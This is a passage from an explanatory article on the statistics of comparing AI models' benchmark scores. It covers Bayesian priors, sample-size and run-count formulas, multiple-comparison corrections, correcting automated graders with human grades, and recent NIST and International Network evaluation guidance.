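A company that wants probabilities can use a Bayesian analysis, provided it shows how much they depend on the prior. It should:

1. Choose the smallest important gap before seeing the scores.
2. State a prior and the reason for it, such as the gaps between comparable models on earlier tests.
3. Calculate the chances that B is better by more than that gap, that the models are practically equivalent and that A is better.
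4. Repeat the calculation with priors that a sceptical reader and an optimistic reader might choose.
5. Make a public claim only if it holds under all of them, at a threshold such as 95%.

For the 2.4-point lead, three priors centred on zero give these results:

| Standard deviation of true gaps | Chance that B is worse | Chance that B leads by more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| flat prior | 9% | 78% |
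| 2 points | 16% | 60% |
| 1 point | 26% | 31% |

Choosing B is right under all three priors because B is more likely to be the better model. But the probability of the claim that B is meaningfully better is below 95% under each prior.

### How many questions, and how many runs?

The company can often calculate the smallest important gap from costs and savings before testing. If a model answers 100,000 customer questions a month and each wrong answer costs $2 in staff time, one percentage point of accuracy saves $2,000 a month. If switching models costs $24,000 and the company wants to recover that within a year, the smallest important gap is 1 point.

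It can then calculate the sample size. For 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, the number of questions is:

N = 7.85 × (data variance + prediction variance/K)/gap²

Here K is the number of times each model answers every question, and the variances are for the difference between the models. At 80% accuracy, Wang's rule gives a total variance of 0.16. Wang found that on MATH500, a set of math problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise, so a plausible split of the variance is 0.03 for data and 0.13 for prediction. The table shows what the company would need to detect a true gap of 2 points.

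| Runs per model | Questions | Answers from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,140 | 3,140 |
| 2 | 1,860 | 3,730 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 5,490 |
| 10 | 840 | 8,440 |

Running each question several times reduces the number of questions needed but increases the total number of answers. With fewer than about 590 questions, no number of runs would be enough, so the company's 500-question test can't reliably detect a 2-point difference in how the models would do on similar questions.

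The best number of runs depends on what a new question costs:

K = √((prediction variance/data variance) × (cost of a new question/cost of one answer from each model))

If a new question costs 20 times as much as a pair of answers, this gives about nine runs per question. If the company already has plenty of unused questions, it should use more of them and run each model once on each question.

Even when two tests have the same average score, extra questions may reduce error more on one and extra runs more on the other. NIST tested 22 language models on two sets of reasoning tasks, word problems about tables of data and logical arguments to judge valid or invalid, and the models averaged roughly 83% on both. Performance varied more from question to question on the table problems, so extra questions would help more there. On the logical arguments, models were less consistent when they answered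 the same question again, so extra runs would help more.

If a company writes five questions about each document, and the differences between the models' scores on questions about the same document have a correlation of 0.2, it needs about 5,650 questions instead of 3,140, or 1.8 times as many. It must also use a clustered standard error, which Miller recommends. The calculation adds up the deviations from the average within each document before squaring them, so that five similar results don't count as five independent ones. Writing only one question per document avoids the problem.

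### Small tests and many comparisons

For tests with fewer than 100 questions, the company should use the Wilson and Bonett–Price intervals instead of the usual formulas or the bootstrap. It should also compute a paired interval rather than check by eye whether two error bars overlap. In Arawjo's experiment with eight prompts and 20 customer messages, bars of one standard error separated in only 0.1% of the random samples, because the bars don't account for all the prompts being tested on the same messages.

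Comparing every pair of eight prompts takes 28 comparisons. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 76%. The Šidák correction keeps the overall chance at 5% by lowering the significance threshold for each of k comparisons to 1 − 0.95^(1/k). The table shows the effect on a 500-question test at 80% accuracy.

| Systems compared | Pairs | Threshold for each p-value | Lead needed |
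|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 3.5 points |
| 3 | 3 | 0.017 | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 5.0 points |
| 8 | 28 | 0.0018 | 5.6 points |
| 40 | 780 | 0.00007 | 7.1 points |

The last row is the case of a developer who tries eight models with five prompts each and compares every combination with every other.

The correction is stricter than necessary when the results are correlated, as they usually are when models answer the same questions. Arawjo recommends two alternatives for p-values. Shaffer's procedure takes into account which hypotheses can be true together. With three models, if A and B differ, C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining hypotheses of equality can be true, and each can be tested at the full 0.05 threshold. The Romano–Wolf procedure resamples the data to estimate how large the biggest difference would get by chance. Arawjo advises against using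 it with fewer than 30 questions because it is unstable with so few.

Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix an inaccurate interval. In the same experiment, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals missed the true difference about 90% of the time, even after a Šidák correction. With Bonett–Price intervals, this happened 0.6% of the time, and across 1,500 samples the method never ruled out the prompt that was truly best. However, the method is so conservative that it can seldom identify the best prompt from 20 messages.

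A company can avoid most of this penalty by naming one main comparison in advance and presenting the others as exploratory. This works only if readers can see that the company chose the main comparison before it had the results. No correction can account for comparisons that the company doesn't report.

### Correcting an automated grader

Prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human grades to correct a biased grader, can also give the automated grades less weight when they are unreliable. Arawjo's version can be written as:

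corrected average = average human grade + w × (average model grade for all answers − average model grade for the answers that people also graded)

The software estimates the weight w from the data. If the grader is useless, w is close to zero and the result depends almost entirely on the human grades. When w is one, the formula is the simpler one used earlier for the student essays.

Arawjo gives a procedure for researchers:

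1. Develop the grader on answers that won't be part of the study.
2. Pick answers for human grading at random. To compare two models on the same questions, people must grade both models' answers to each question picked.
3. Collect at least 30 human grades for each model. His software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15.
4. Calculate ρ², the squared correlation between human and model grades. It should be at least 0.4, and below about 0.2 the grader isn't worth using.
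5. Apply the correction however good the agreement looks.

At a ρ² of 0.4, the grader makes each human grade worth about 1.5 human grades used without it. At 0.6, each is worth about 2.3, and at 0.2 the gain can be as small as 6%.

If the grader agrees with people on all 30 answers in a sample, the method treats the grader as free of error, although 30 answers are too few to establish that. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial disagreements per model, one in each direction, and telling readers about them.

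### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until 31 March. The draft describes voluntary, preliminary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It is intended mainly for technical staff at organizations that build, use or test AI systems.

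NIST's February report on statistical models says that no single formula suits every evaluation and recommends that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they mean. It also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty along with each AI model's ability. In NIST's tests, these gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. The gain depends on extra assumptions, although the models provide some ways to check them.

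The International Network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, around the time its members met in Seoul, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports. The Network advises evaluators to:

- use a power analysis, where possible, to decide how many questions they need
- run several trials per question, as far as the budget allows
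- report standard errors or intervals
- check automated graders against human judgments, and consider prediction-powered inference
- keep records of every setting they tried, including the ones they discarded

It also treats preregistration as best practice. Evaluators would document and approve their experiments, and even draft the results report, before starting work on the model.

To prevent selection from inflating scores, the Network tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and report results from another. Its rule of thumb is two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final evaluation, though it says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. On a 500-question benchmark, this split leaves 100 to 150 questions for the reported score. At 80% accuracy, the lead needed for significance then rises from 3.5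 points, using all 500 questions, to between 6 and 8. An evaluator who needs to detect small gaps should tune on far fewer questions than the Network suggests.

Interpreting results is outside the document's scope. An evaluator could follow all its advice and still have no rule for when to say one model is better than another.

On 24 November 2026, NIST announced a further draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Uplift studies measure how much a system improves what people can do, for example compared with an internet search. They need human participants, so they face the same problem of small samples as the coach. When the task is dangerous, missing a real difference is usually worse than reporting a false one.

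### "The benchmark is a fixed set of tasks"

Some developers might reply that they make claims only about the questions in the benchmark, so data noise, the error from the choice of questions, doesn't apply. That is correct for benchmark accuracy, which NIST accepts as a legitimate thing to measure.

This makes little difference if each model runs once. With the variances assumed above, leaving out data noise reduces the standard error of B's lead from 1.79 to 1.61 points and the p-value from 0.18 to 0.14. It matters much more after ten runs. If B still led by 2.4 points, the lead would be nearly five standard errors with data noise left out, so B would almost certainly be better at these 500 questions. For similar questions in general, including data noise, the p-value would be 0.01, and a minimal-effects test against 1 point would give 0.07.

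The developer must then claim only what the runs support. Ten runs would justify saying that B scores higher on these 500 questions. The broader claim that B is better at programming concerns tasks outside the benchmark, so its uncertainty includes data noise.

Wang considers a stronger form of this objection, that a few very hard tasks can be enough because nobody can guess the answers. He agrees that if a model solved a famous open problem, nobody would complain about a sample of one. But most models fail such problems, and we learn almost nothing from a failure everyone expected. Once several models can solve some of the tasks, chance affects the differences between their scores as it would on any other tasks. He suggests learning more from each hard task by studying how the model solved it, as an interviewer does, instead of recording only success or failure.

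### "Repeated runs cost too much"

Running an agent ten times on hundreds of long tasks can be expensive, and the Network says it is still unclear which practices evaluators with small budgets should prioritize. Often, a budget is better spent on more questions than on repeated runs. With 5,000 answers from each model, the standard error is 0.93 points for ten runs of 500 questions and 0.57 points for one run of 5,000 questions. Repeated runs make sense when new questions are scarce or expensive.

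Pairing requires no extra testing, because the models have already answered the same questions. A small trial run can catch faults before an evaluator pays for the full test. Wang proposes that the owners of each benchmark measure its noise once, across many pairs of models, so that other researchers can look up the standard error for models of similar accuracy. If owners released the result for every question, ideally from several runs, outsiders could measure the noise themselves.
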